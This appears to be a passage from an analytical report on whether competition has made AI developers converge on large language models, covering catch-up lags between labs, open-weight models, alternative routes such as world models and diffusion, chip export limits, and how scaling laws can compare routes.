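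Ten years later, all the leading developers were building large language models. The concentration claim is that competition causes this kind of convergence, so we can use the history to test it. The test depends on why each company moved to language models and how long the others took to follow.

### From several bets to one

Google had the transformer first, as well as the chips and engineers to build on it. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee, says the laboratory clearly had the ability and resources to build large language models, but OpenAI bet on them first. According to the essay, many people in 2019 saw OpenAI as a company without a clear focus, which gave it something to prove. This resembles the earlier example of a trailing firm that gambles on a different route, while DeepMind had less reason to gamble because it had Google's income behind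 it.

OpenAI committed to larger models in steps, with each model serving as a trial for the next. GPT-2 (2019) had about 13 times as many parameters (adjustable connection strengths) as the first GPT model (2018), and GPT-3 (2020) had more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

In October 2020, five months after publishing GPT-3, OpenAI ended its robotics research. The team had already taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI told VentureBeat that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, led to faster progress. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba added that plenty of other fields were very rich in data. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes Zaremba as saying that the team had expected to get a long way with reinforcement learning on data its systems generated themselves. He still believed in the approach but thought that some components needed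 for AGI were missing.

OpenAI compared its own projects and moved people to the ones that were improving fastest. No rival had beaten it at robotics, so it was choosing based on the progress it expected. But the comparison favoured language, because an enormous amount of text was already on the internet, whereas robot data had to come from robots or simulations. OpenAI had good evidence about which route was easiest to advance next, but much less about which would reach transformative AI soonest.

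### How quickly rivals followed

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses case studies of nine models to measure how long other developers took to catch up with GPT-3. DeepMind completed a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not announce it until December 2021. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Its computing cost roughly $6 million, including experiments and failed runs, compared with roughly $49 million for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved.

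A shortage of computing power, and then of expertise, held back most would-be imitators. Google and DeepMind had enough of both but, according to Rethink Priorities, had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up imitation more than anything else did. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, somebody else would have made the discovery about six months later, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. Such a short delay would mean that the field was close to finding this route anyway, but the estimate is a researcher's judgement about something nobody could observe.

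OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. In 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* describes the merger as part of Google's response to OpenAI.

The lags behind later models are easier to measure. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table shows how long other developers took to match two of OpenAI's models on this index.

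| OpenAI model | Release | First rival to match its score | Fifth rival to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Anthropic, after 11.5 months | Alibaba, after 18 months |
| o1-preview, the first reasoning model | September 2024 | DeepSeek, after 4 months | Alibaba, after 7.5 months |

Rivals caught up more than twice as fast the second time. These figures are approximate, because the 90 percent range for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130, and progress in 2023 was so slow that a few points could represent many months. The time to catch up also depends on which version of o1 is the target. DeepSeek's R1 beat the preview but not the full version that OpenAI released in December 2024. Google passed the full version in March 2025, and DeepSeek did so only in September.

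Companies had a strong reason to follow o1 with reasoning models of their own. After its release, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. At those rates, a company that ignored reasoning would have fallen about eight points further behind each year. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because the slower trend comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when budgets were smaller. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

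This history supports the concentration claim, but competition did not produce convergence right away. DeepMind and OpenAI were already rivals in 2016, yet they spread their effort widely. They converged after one company publicly showed that a method worked, first with GPT-3 and ChatGPT and then with o1. A forecaster in 2016 who expected competition to pick one route would have been right, but could not have told from competition alone which route it would be. The short lags also suggest that a company whose unusual method fails could copy the winner and be back near the front within a year, if it has the chips and staff.

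### How similar the leading systems are

By early August 2026, the best models from eight developers were within nine points of one another on Epoch AI's index. The last column below converts each gap into months at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1 |
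| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the lower five could easily be in a different order. The top scores have stayed close since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

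The leading developers also use the same main components and training methods. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, describes the standard system as a large transformer, pre-trained on human text and fine-tuned partly by reinforcement learning, that reasons at length and uses tools when it answers. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in autumn 2026, OpenAI likewise credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

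Developers with near-equal scores are moving at similar speeds, but they may have made different choices. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Over the same period, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from scaling up pretraining as well. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it led the best models from these three companies by only three to six points. Two different ways of using computing power had produced similar results, so a forecaster could not have treated either as the only one worth following.

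SemiAnalysis attributes this difference to pre-training problems that OpenAI has since fixed, and expects faster progress now that the company can improve both stages. OpenAI didn't plan the difference as a hedge, and its recipe became more like the others' once it could do what they were doing.

Other differences may be hidden, because companies publish little about their best models. The newsletter Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", which would mean that the model passes its intermediate results through some of the same layers more than once. This would let it do more computation on a hard problem without more parameters. OpenAI did not say this in its announcement, and even if the description is right, the model would still be a transformer.

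### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its architecture and size are easy to inspect and its results are easier to build on. If such models keep performing nearly as well as those of the leading developers, most of what those developers know must be spreading.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or eight points. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a wider gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private, which suggests that open models owe some of their scores to preparation for well-known questions. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

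Results on specific skills fall between these estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

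A lag of four to ten months is short compared with the decades that separated the first dynamos from electric factories. The short lag also gives companies a reason to stay on the common route, because any of them can start from a free model that was at the frontier a few months earlier, while a company that invents a different kind of system has no such starting point.

### World models

The best-known alternative to the language model is the world model. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), said such a model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). An agent with a good world model can simulate a plan before carrying it out.

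Supporters of world models think that text alone gives a poor picture of physical reality. One piece of evidence is a 2024 experiment with a language model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes until the researchers asked for a detour, when its performance collapsed, apparently because it had no usable map of the city. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, describes this result and the two main ways of building a world model.

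The more common way is to predict everything the agent will see. Let *x* be the current video frames, *a* an action and *y* the frames that follow. A predictor *P* learns to make the error

‖*P*(*x*, *a*) − *y*‖²

as small as possible, which means getting every pixel right. LeCun thinks this wastes effort. Someone who sees a glass fall off a table expects it to break but doesn't predict the position of each splinter. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, first uses an encoder *E* to turn the frames into a shorter description and then predicts the description:

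‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖².

The encoder can now leave out details that don't matter. But it could also make the error zero by giving every scene the same description, so developers need another rule to prevent this. What the encoder keeps may not be useful for planning. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on JEPA, said in the survey that whether it will be is the biggest unknown.

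Both approaches have produced working systems, but mostly on narrow tasks:

| System | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta, June 2025) | Predicts descriptions of hidden parts of a video | Learns how objects move without reproducing every detail |
| Dreamer 4 (Google DeepMind, September 2025) | Learns a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of human players, then practises inside it | Finds diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions |
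| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | Generates an interactive environment from a description | Users can explore a scene for several minutes |
| Marble (World Labs) | Generates a consistent three-dimensional scene from text | Works mainly as a tool for making 3D scenes |

Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, thinks that its framework will solve the central problem in robotics and that the remaining needs are mainly data, computing power and refinement. He is extrapolating confidently from a video game. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries that people use "world model" as a label for whatever current AI lacks. Joshua Tenenbaum doubts that making world models larger will reproduce the richness of human thought.

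The taxi experiment is also weaker evidence than it was in 2024, because it tested a model trained only on directions and today's language models are far more capable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which players must work out the rules for themselves. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize, whose co-founder François Chollet accused OpenAI of delaying AGI. The score weakens the argument that systems built on language cannot learn how an unfamiliar environment works, though it doesn't prove that the model could do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

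World models have attracted substantial funding, but very little compared with language models. AMI Labs raised more than $1 billion in 2026, and World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, raised $230 million that year. According to ABC News, investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The two fundraising rounds together equal about 0.12 percent of just one trillion dollars. This comparison is crude, because it sets two investments against commitments that cover many years, and because Google funds its world models and language models from the same budget. But even if the alternatives to language models had ten times as much funding, they would still receive only a small fraction of the total.

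Some researchers are moving as well as money, though most are not. Louis Castricato had studied language models for nearly eight years when he left his doctorate at Brown University, because he thought the fundamental research was over and only applications remained. His small company, Overworld, now builds video-game worlds that change as a player moves through them.

### Departures from the transformer

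Other developers still train models to predict text but change the architecture. A standard transformer compares every word in a passage with every other word, so a passage ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. In a linear architecture, the work grows in proportion to the length, so the longer passage needs only ten times as much work. However, the model has to compress what it has read and may lose a detail that matters later.

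The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, combined this idea with artificial neurons that fire only when their input is strong enough, roughly as brain cells do. Much of the network stays idle at any moment, which saves energy. *AI之问* (2026), an opinion article on a Chinese state website, says that the resulting model, SpikingBrain 1.0, matched mainstream models with about 2 percent of their training data and ran entirely on Chinese-made chips.

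That comparison makes the new design look better than it should, because the developers converted an existing transformer and then trained it further, so SpikingBrain inherited knowledge from a model that had already learned from far more data. Its largest version has 76 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports. But if developers can turn a trained transformer into a more efficient kind of network, they don't have to choose between the two at the start, and the difficulty of switching does much less to protect the dominant route.

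Reinforcement learning could also take over the first stage of training, so that a system would learn mainly by acting and seeing what happened instead of starting with human text. OpenAI's robotics team hoped for something close to this, and Genewein and colleagues list it among the possible breaks with current practice. The approach is attractive because experience doesn't run out the way human writing does. But a system that knows nothing at the start may need an enormous number of attempts before it does anything worth rewarding, which explains why developers have so far preferred to begin with text.

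New laboratories do not necessarily bring new routes. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, released its first Inkling models in July 2026. The best of them scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, matching GPT-5, which was released eleven months earlier. A newcomer could therefore get within about a year of the leaders, but this is evidence that the common route has become accessible, not that Thinking Machines found a new one.

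Brain emulation is the most distinct alternative and probably the furthest away. In October 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how strong the connections are and how they change with experience. Language models could bring emulation closer by speeding up the analysis of brain scans, but they would then probably transform research before a human brain could be emulated.

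### When chips decide which route is quickest

Rivals do not all have the same resources, so the quickest route for one may be slow for another. Suppose a route needs *R* years of research followed by *K* units of computing, and a developer has *c* units available each year. It takes

*R* + *K*/*c*

years. Let route A need one year of research and 100 units of computing, while route B needs three years and 20 units. A developer with 50 units a year finishes A in 3 years and B in 3.4, so it should choose A. A developer with 10 units a year would need 11 years for A but only 5 for B. The two routes are equally fast for a developer with 40 units a year. In a race between a rich developer and a poor one, competition pushes them towards different routes, even if both know all the figures.

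The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes China a test of this reasoning. Chinese companies have made do with less computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored only two points lower than GPT-5.

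Some of that saving came from general progress. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls three- to sixfold a year. At that rate, progress between the two releases would reduce an elevenfold difference to between five- and sevenfold. The remaining difference may reflect cleverer methods, learning from models that others had already built, or errors in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI marks as speculative.

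One common way to reduce computation is the mixture of experts, in which a network uses only some of its parts for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, or about 9 percent. Western developers use the method too. Chinese companies have kept to the shared route and looked for a cheaper version of it, but they still want scale. Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model at its release, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4.

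The example above leaves out imitation, which may explain why these companies have not chosen a more unusual route. A developer that can learn from published methods and other companies' outputs needs less research time and computing power for route A, but gets no such help with route B. A chip shortage favours a different route most strongly when there is no successful leader to copy.

The pressure is increasing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to access chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

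The estimate fits the record of Moonshot, which released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At the trend of 14 points a year, an extra six months between releases would let the frontier move about seven points further ahead each time. Chinese developers would then have more reason to try designs such as SpikingBrain that run on domestic chips. They might also copy more or find other ways to get computing power, either of which would keep them on the common route.

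Funding also affects which approach small companies elsewhere choose. AMI Labs, with $1 billion, could not outspend OpenAI on language models. LeCun and his investors expect JEPA to reach practical uses sooner because it needs less training data. An approach that needs fewer resources may be the fastest for a company of that size, even if it would be second-best for Google.

### Four pathways beyond human-level AI

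Genewein and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, ask how human-level AGI might lead to superintelligence, a related question about a later stage. They define superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and they describe four pathways to it.

The first route is to keep scaling. One estimate is that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these increase effective computing about elevenfold a year, which is rounded down to ten. Even if no individual system became cleverer, developers could run far more copies at far higher speeds.

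The second pathway is a change of paradigm, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. Their examples include spiking neurons, reinforcement learning from the start and explicit world models. They distinguish these from improvements to current models, such as better memory or the ability to keep learning after release. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods need some additions to reach human-level AGI, though many researchers inside the leading companies are working on those additions.

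In the third pathway, the superintelligence is a group of AI agents rather than a single agent, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. A group gains from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities, though it is unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from specialising.

The fourth route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Systems could improve their own code and chips, produce useful data and tools for their successors, or divide work more efficiently and use what they save for further research. The process might accelerate sharply, or it might stall because experiments take time and nobody can check superhuman results quickly enough.

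Genewein and colleagues expect progress on all four pathways in parallel, though at different speeds. The pathways don't block one another, and success on one may help the others. For example, scaling provides the computing power for larger groups of agents, and those agents may discover a new paradigm. If scaling slows, companies are likely to search harder for alternatives.

This picture is reasonable, but the pathways compete for chips. A company can use an hour of a chip's time to train a bigger model, run another agent or test a new design, but not all three. The pathways can therefore advance in parallel even if companies divide their effort among them very unequally, and the concentration claim is about that division.

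The report also suggests a reason to study scaling that is unrelated to rivalry. Scaling is the only one of the four pathways for which forecasters can fit a model to past data, so they may concentrate on it even if they think a new paradigm is just as likely to matter.

The pathways begin at human-level AI, so they don't cover how the first transformative AI will arrive. The two stages overlap, though, because AI could transform research while it is still worse than people at many other things. The fourth pathway would then begin before AI reached human level.

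### Rivals, hedges or future parts

An alternative to the language model is a rival if it could reach transformative AI by itself and replace the common route. It is a hedge if developers fund it as a backup to their main plan. Developers may also build the useful part of an alternative into their existing systems.

The history of reinforcement learning favours the third possibility. In 2016 it was central to a route based on games and robots. That route looked like a losing one by 2020, when OpenAI closed its robotics team because other work was moving faster. But reinforcement learning became one of the main sources of progress on the winning route, language models, where developers used it first to train models on human feedback and then as the basis for o1. Epoch AI found that the best capability scores began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when leading laboratories turned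 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

World models could follow the same course. LeCun, their most prominent advocate, sees them as one component of a complete intelligent system. Google DeepMind already develops them beside its language models, which gives it both an alternative to language models and components to combine with them. If AMI Labs shows that JEPA makes robots much better at planning, larger companies will try to copy it, and past lags suggest the first could succeed within a year. Linear architectures look even easier to absorb, since SpikingBrain showed that an existing transformer can be converted into one.

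AMI Labs and World Labs could still succeed independently as rivals in robotics, where understanding physical space better may matter more than knowledge from text and language-model companies have less of a head start. Brain emulation is also a rival in principle, but nobody seems likely to complete it before another approach produces transformative AI. For transformative AI that works mainly through research and software, the evidence in 2026 suggests that developers are converging on a common route and adding whatever other methods prove useful.

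The concentration claim is therefore close to true if a route means training large neural networks that begin with human text. It is less informative than it sounds because the methods within that route keep changing. A forecaster who expected progress to come from language models when GPT-3 appeared would have been right about the general approach. But GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and a forecast based on making it bigger would have missed the reinforcement learning and long reasoning behind much of the later progress.

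## What scaling measurements can show about which route is fastest

Developers have converged on language models, but another route might have been quicker. The most direct evidence about which route is faster comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to small training runs to predict how well a method will perform with more computing power. With a scaling law for each of two routes, a forecaster can estimate which will reach a given level of performance first.

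### How researchers fit a curve

The usual formula is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*).

*C* is the computing power, or compute, used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

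*E* is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody's writing is completely predictable. The coefficient *a* sets how high the curve sits above the floor, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly the loss falls toward the floor as compute increases. Halving the distance to the floor takes about a million times as much compute if *b* is 0.05, and about a thousand times as much if *b* is 0.1.

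To fit the curve, researchers choose a compute budget and train models of several sizes on it. Larger models get less text, so that every run costs the same. The smallest models can't absorb enough and the largest see too little text, so the losses form a U shape, and the bottom of the U is the best loss for that budget. Researchers repeat this with several budgets and then use the fact that

log(*L* − *E*) = log *a* − *b* log *C*,

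which is a straight line with slope −*b*. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger run.

Such forecasts can be accurate even for models that use far more compute than the ones measured. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

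### When two curves cross

Suppose routes A and B have the same floor. A's loss above the floor is 10*C*^(−0.05) and B's is 20*C*^(−0.08), with compute in arbitrary units. A is better at first, but B improves faster. They are equal when *C*^0.03 = 2, which gives a crossover point of

*C* = 2^(1/0.03) ≈ 10^10.

To turn compute into dates, a forecaster needs to know how fast budgets grow. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the last decade, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If both routes get the same budget, the order of arrival depends on the target:

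| Target loss above the floor | Compute A needs | Compute B needs | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^8 | A, by 1.3 years |
| 3.15 | 10^10 | 10^10 | Both together |
| 2 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | B, by 2.5 years |

If B's exponent is really 0.07 instead of 0.08, the crossover moves to 2^50, or about 10^15. Reaching it takes 100,000 times as much compute as before, or about eight more years of growth. This error of 0.01 also reverses the last row of the table, so that A becomes the faster route and reaches the target about six months before B.

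The eight-year figure is pessimistic because the calculation changes the slope while keeping B's coefficient at exactly 20, which also moves the curve in the range where researchers have data. If they had measured both losses accurately at a million units of compute and were wrong only about the slope beyond that point, the same error would move the crossover to about 10^12, a delay of a little over three years. Experiments close to the crossover are therefore much more useful than experiments far below it.

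Equal budgets are also unrealistic, because the alternatives to language models receive little money. In the original example, B needs a thirtieth of A's compute to reach a loss of 2 above the floor, but if B's developers had a hundredth of A's budget, they would still finish about ten months later than A's. A forecaster should use the budgets that the routes will get, but a test of the efficiency claim has to give them the same budget.

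### Transformers and the networks they replaced

Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws that most later work builds on. They found that transformers gained more than LSTMs from extra parameters because transformers made better use of long passages, as Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*.

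Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, repeated the comparison in terms of compute. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. With an assumed floor of 1.9, the fitted losses above the floor were

- 86.2*C*^(−0.093) for the transformer
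- 39.7*C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

These curves cross at about 10^13 FLOPs, well below the 10^16 at which the fits begin, so the transformer was ahead throughout the fitted range, and its lead grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the ratio was about 77 at the budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

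A company that compared the two designs only in small trials would have picked the right one but badly underestimated its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse in small trials and better in large ones, as route B does in the example above. Vicarious selection would then reject the faster route.

Their results also bear on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency had improved roughly 20,000-fold in about nine years. It credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, or about 20 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts the same. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and they attribute 72 percent of it, on the same scale, to the switch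 from LSTMs to transformers. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most past gains to many small changes.

Much of the disagreement is about how to count a gain that grows with scale. If the transformer's advantage grows as budgets grow, an observer who assumes a fixed advantage will credit the increase to later inventions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to one change of architecture. If they are right, a forecaster who watches only for small improvements to the current route could miss the next such change.

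Their total is very uncertain, though. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller and held the losses at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. They also acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

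Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that good but neglected methods become harder to overlook as budgets grow, if such methods gain more at larger scales. Its example is that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. This is a reason to doubt that a vastly better architecture could go unnoticed for long, though someone would still have to try it with a large budget.

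### Rankings that change with scale

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer wasn't always best at a given size, but it improved most consistently as models grew. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search for better designs, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The Performer, an early linear architecture, improved less between the middle size and the next one up. Its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the ordinary transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

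Some of these differences may come from tuning, because Tay and colleagues used the same basic training settings for every architecture. Chen and colleagues added a small operation to a transformer that made it improve faster with scale, but that advantage disappeared when they trained it with the standard transformer's settings. They therefore developed a separate training recipe for each design.

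Chen and colleagues' most successful design starts training with fewer layers, then copies some of them partway through to make the network deeper. At 10^18 FLOPs, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match it, and at 10^20 it needed 1.55 times as much. They then tested their scaling curve on a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times as much compute as any run used to fit it. The loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They project that the compute saving will reach 2.7-fold at 10^25 FLOPs, equivalent to about nine months of budget growth. That would help a company in a race, but as an improvement to the existing route.

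Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models depend only on general features of how such networks work, so changes in design and data affect only the coefficients. If they are right, there is little reason to expect today's language models to overtake one another as they grow, and fairly small trials should rank them correctly. Chen and colleagues' results count against a strict version of this view, although the changes in exponent they found are small.

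Small changes are also hard to measure. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted curves to a transformer and to a hybrid that combines the transformer's attention mechanism with recurrent layers. The fits were excellent, but for its main comparison the study gave all the architectures the same exponents to make the conclusions more robust. That comparison therefore can't show whether one architecture improves faster than another, because it assumes they improve at the same rate.

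Liu and Gore's argument applies to current language models, and they think other kinds of system might have better exponents. A forecaster could therefore accept their view and still expect a more distant route, such as a world model, to overtake language models.

### Diffusion models and scarce text

Text diffusion is a better test of rival routes because it changes what the model learns to do. The most common kind of text diffusion model learns to fill in words hidden at random during training, rather than to predict the next word. It can write several words at once, which makes it faster to run.

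In 2025, Nie and colleagues estimated that such a model needs about 16 times as much training compute as a next-word model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this figure. They got a similar result with the original method, then changed one thing at a time:

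| Diffusion method | Compute needed, relative to a next-word model |
|---|---|
| Original design and scoring | 17.8 |
| Same trained models, exact scoring | 12.8 |
| Text divided into blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with finished and hidden text in separate parts of the network | 7.8 |
| Same design, blocks of 4 | 3.0 |

More than a quarter of the original penalty came from the scoring. The older method gave only an upper limit on the diffusion model's loss and tested the model on filling in words in a random order that nobody uses in practice. The rest of the improvement came from better designs. A scaling curve from 2025 would have made diffusion look much less promising than it did a year later, after more people had worked on it.

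The smallest blocks also make diffusion more like the dominant route, since a model with blocks of one token would predict the next token. The figure of 3.0 is therefore partly a result of moving towards that route. A model that writes at most four tokens at a time also loses some of the speed that made diffusion attractive.

The fitted exponents are 0.0618 for the next-word model and 0.0659 for the original diffusion design with exact scoring, so diffusion improves slightly faster as compute grows. Extending the two curves gives a crossover at about 10^37 FLOPs, where the loss would be about 0.2. A loss that low is impossible if the floor is near the 1.7 to 2 that other researchers have found for web text. The curves can cross there only because Wang and colleagues, like earlier researchers on diffusion, used a formula with no floor. The best of the new designs would cross the next-word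 curve even later, at around 10^50 FLOPs, although it needs far less compute than the original diffusion design at every scale tested.

Wang and colleagues avoid this kind of extrapolation and compare the methods only within the range they measured. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extrapolates from curves fitted to models of up to 570 million parameters. It concludes that uniform diffusion, which replaces words with random ones instead of hiding them, might eventually overtake next-word training as models grow. The exponents differ so slightly that this result is little more than a reason to run larger experiments.

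The comparison changes when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on only 25 million to 100 million tokens of text, repeated up to 800 times. Next-word models performed better at first, but diffusion models overtook them once they began to memorise the text. With 100 million tokens, the best next-word model was trained for 50 passes through the text and the best diffusion model for 500. A diffusion model can keep learning from the same passage because different words are hidden on each pass.

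Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate how much repeated text is worth with a formula from earlier work. If *U* is the number of different tokens and *n* the number of readings, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

*U*[1 + *R*(1 − e^(−(*n* − 1)/*R*))],

where *R* is about 15 for next-word models and about 500 for diffusion models. After 100 readings of 100 million tokens, each model has read 10 billion tokens. By this formula, they count as about 1.6 billion fresh tokens for the next-word model and 9.1 billion for the diffusion model.

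Diffusion models take longer to overtake next-word models when there is more unique text to train on. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained both kinds of model on 96 billion tokens in total and varied how many were unique. Diffusion overtook next-word training with 0.5 billion unique tokens, but with more than about 1.5 billion it did not do so within the training run. Leading language models train on vastly more text than this, so the result doesn't show that their developers chose the slower route. It matters more for robotics and medicine, where data are already scarce. It could also matter for language if developers use up the public supply of human text, which may happen by 2028 according to a projection cited by Prabhudesai and colleagues.

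Developers can also adapt next-word models to limited text. Chen and colleagues trained transformers for ten passes over 100 million tokens, and found that passing the data repeatedly through the same layers reduced memorisation. Using 2.2 times less compute, these looped models matched the best loss of a carefully tuned standard transformer. A shortage of text might therefore lead developers to modify next-word models before it leads them to switch to diffusion.

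### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in language models, but researchers have had less success in predicting its results. The usual measure is the share of problems a model solves, which can't rise above 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

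*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*M* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₕ/*C*)^*k*).

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *M* is the ceiling that the method approaches, *C*ₕ is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and *k* controls the steepness.

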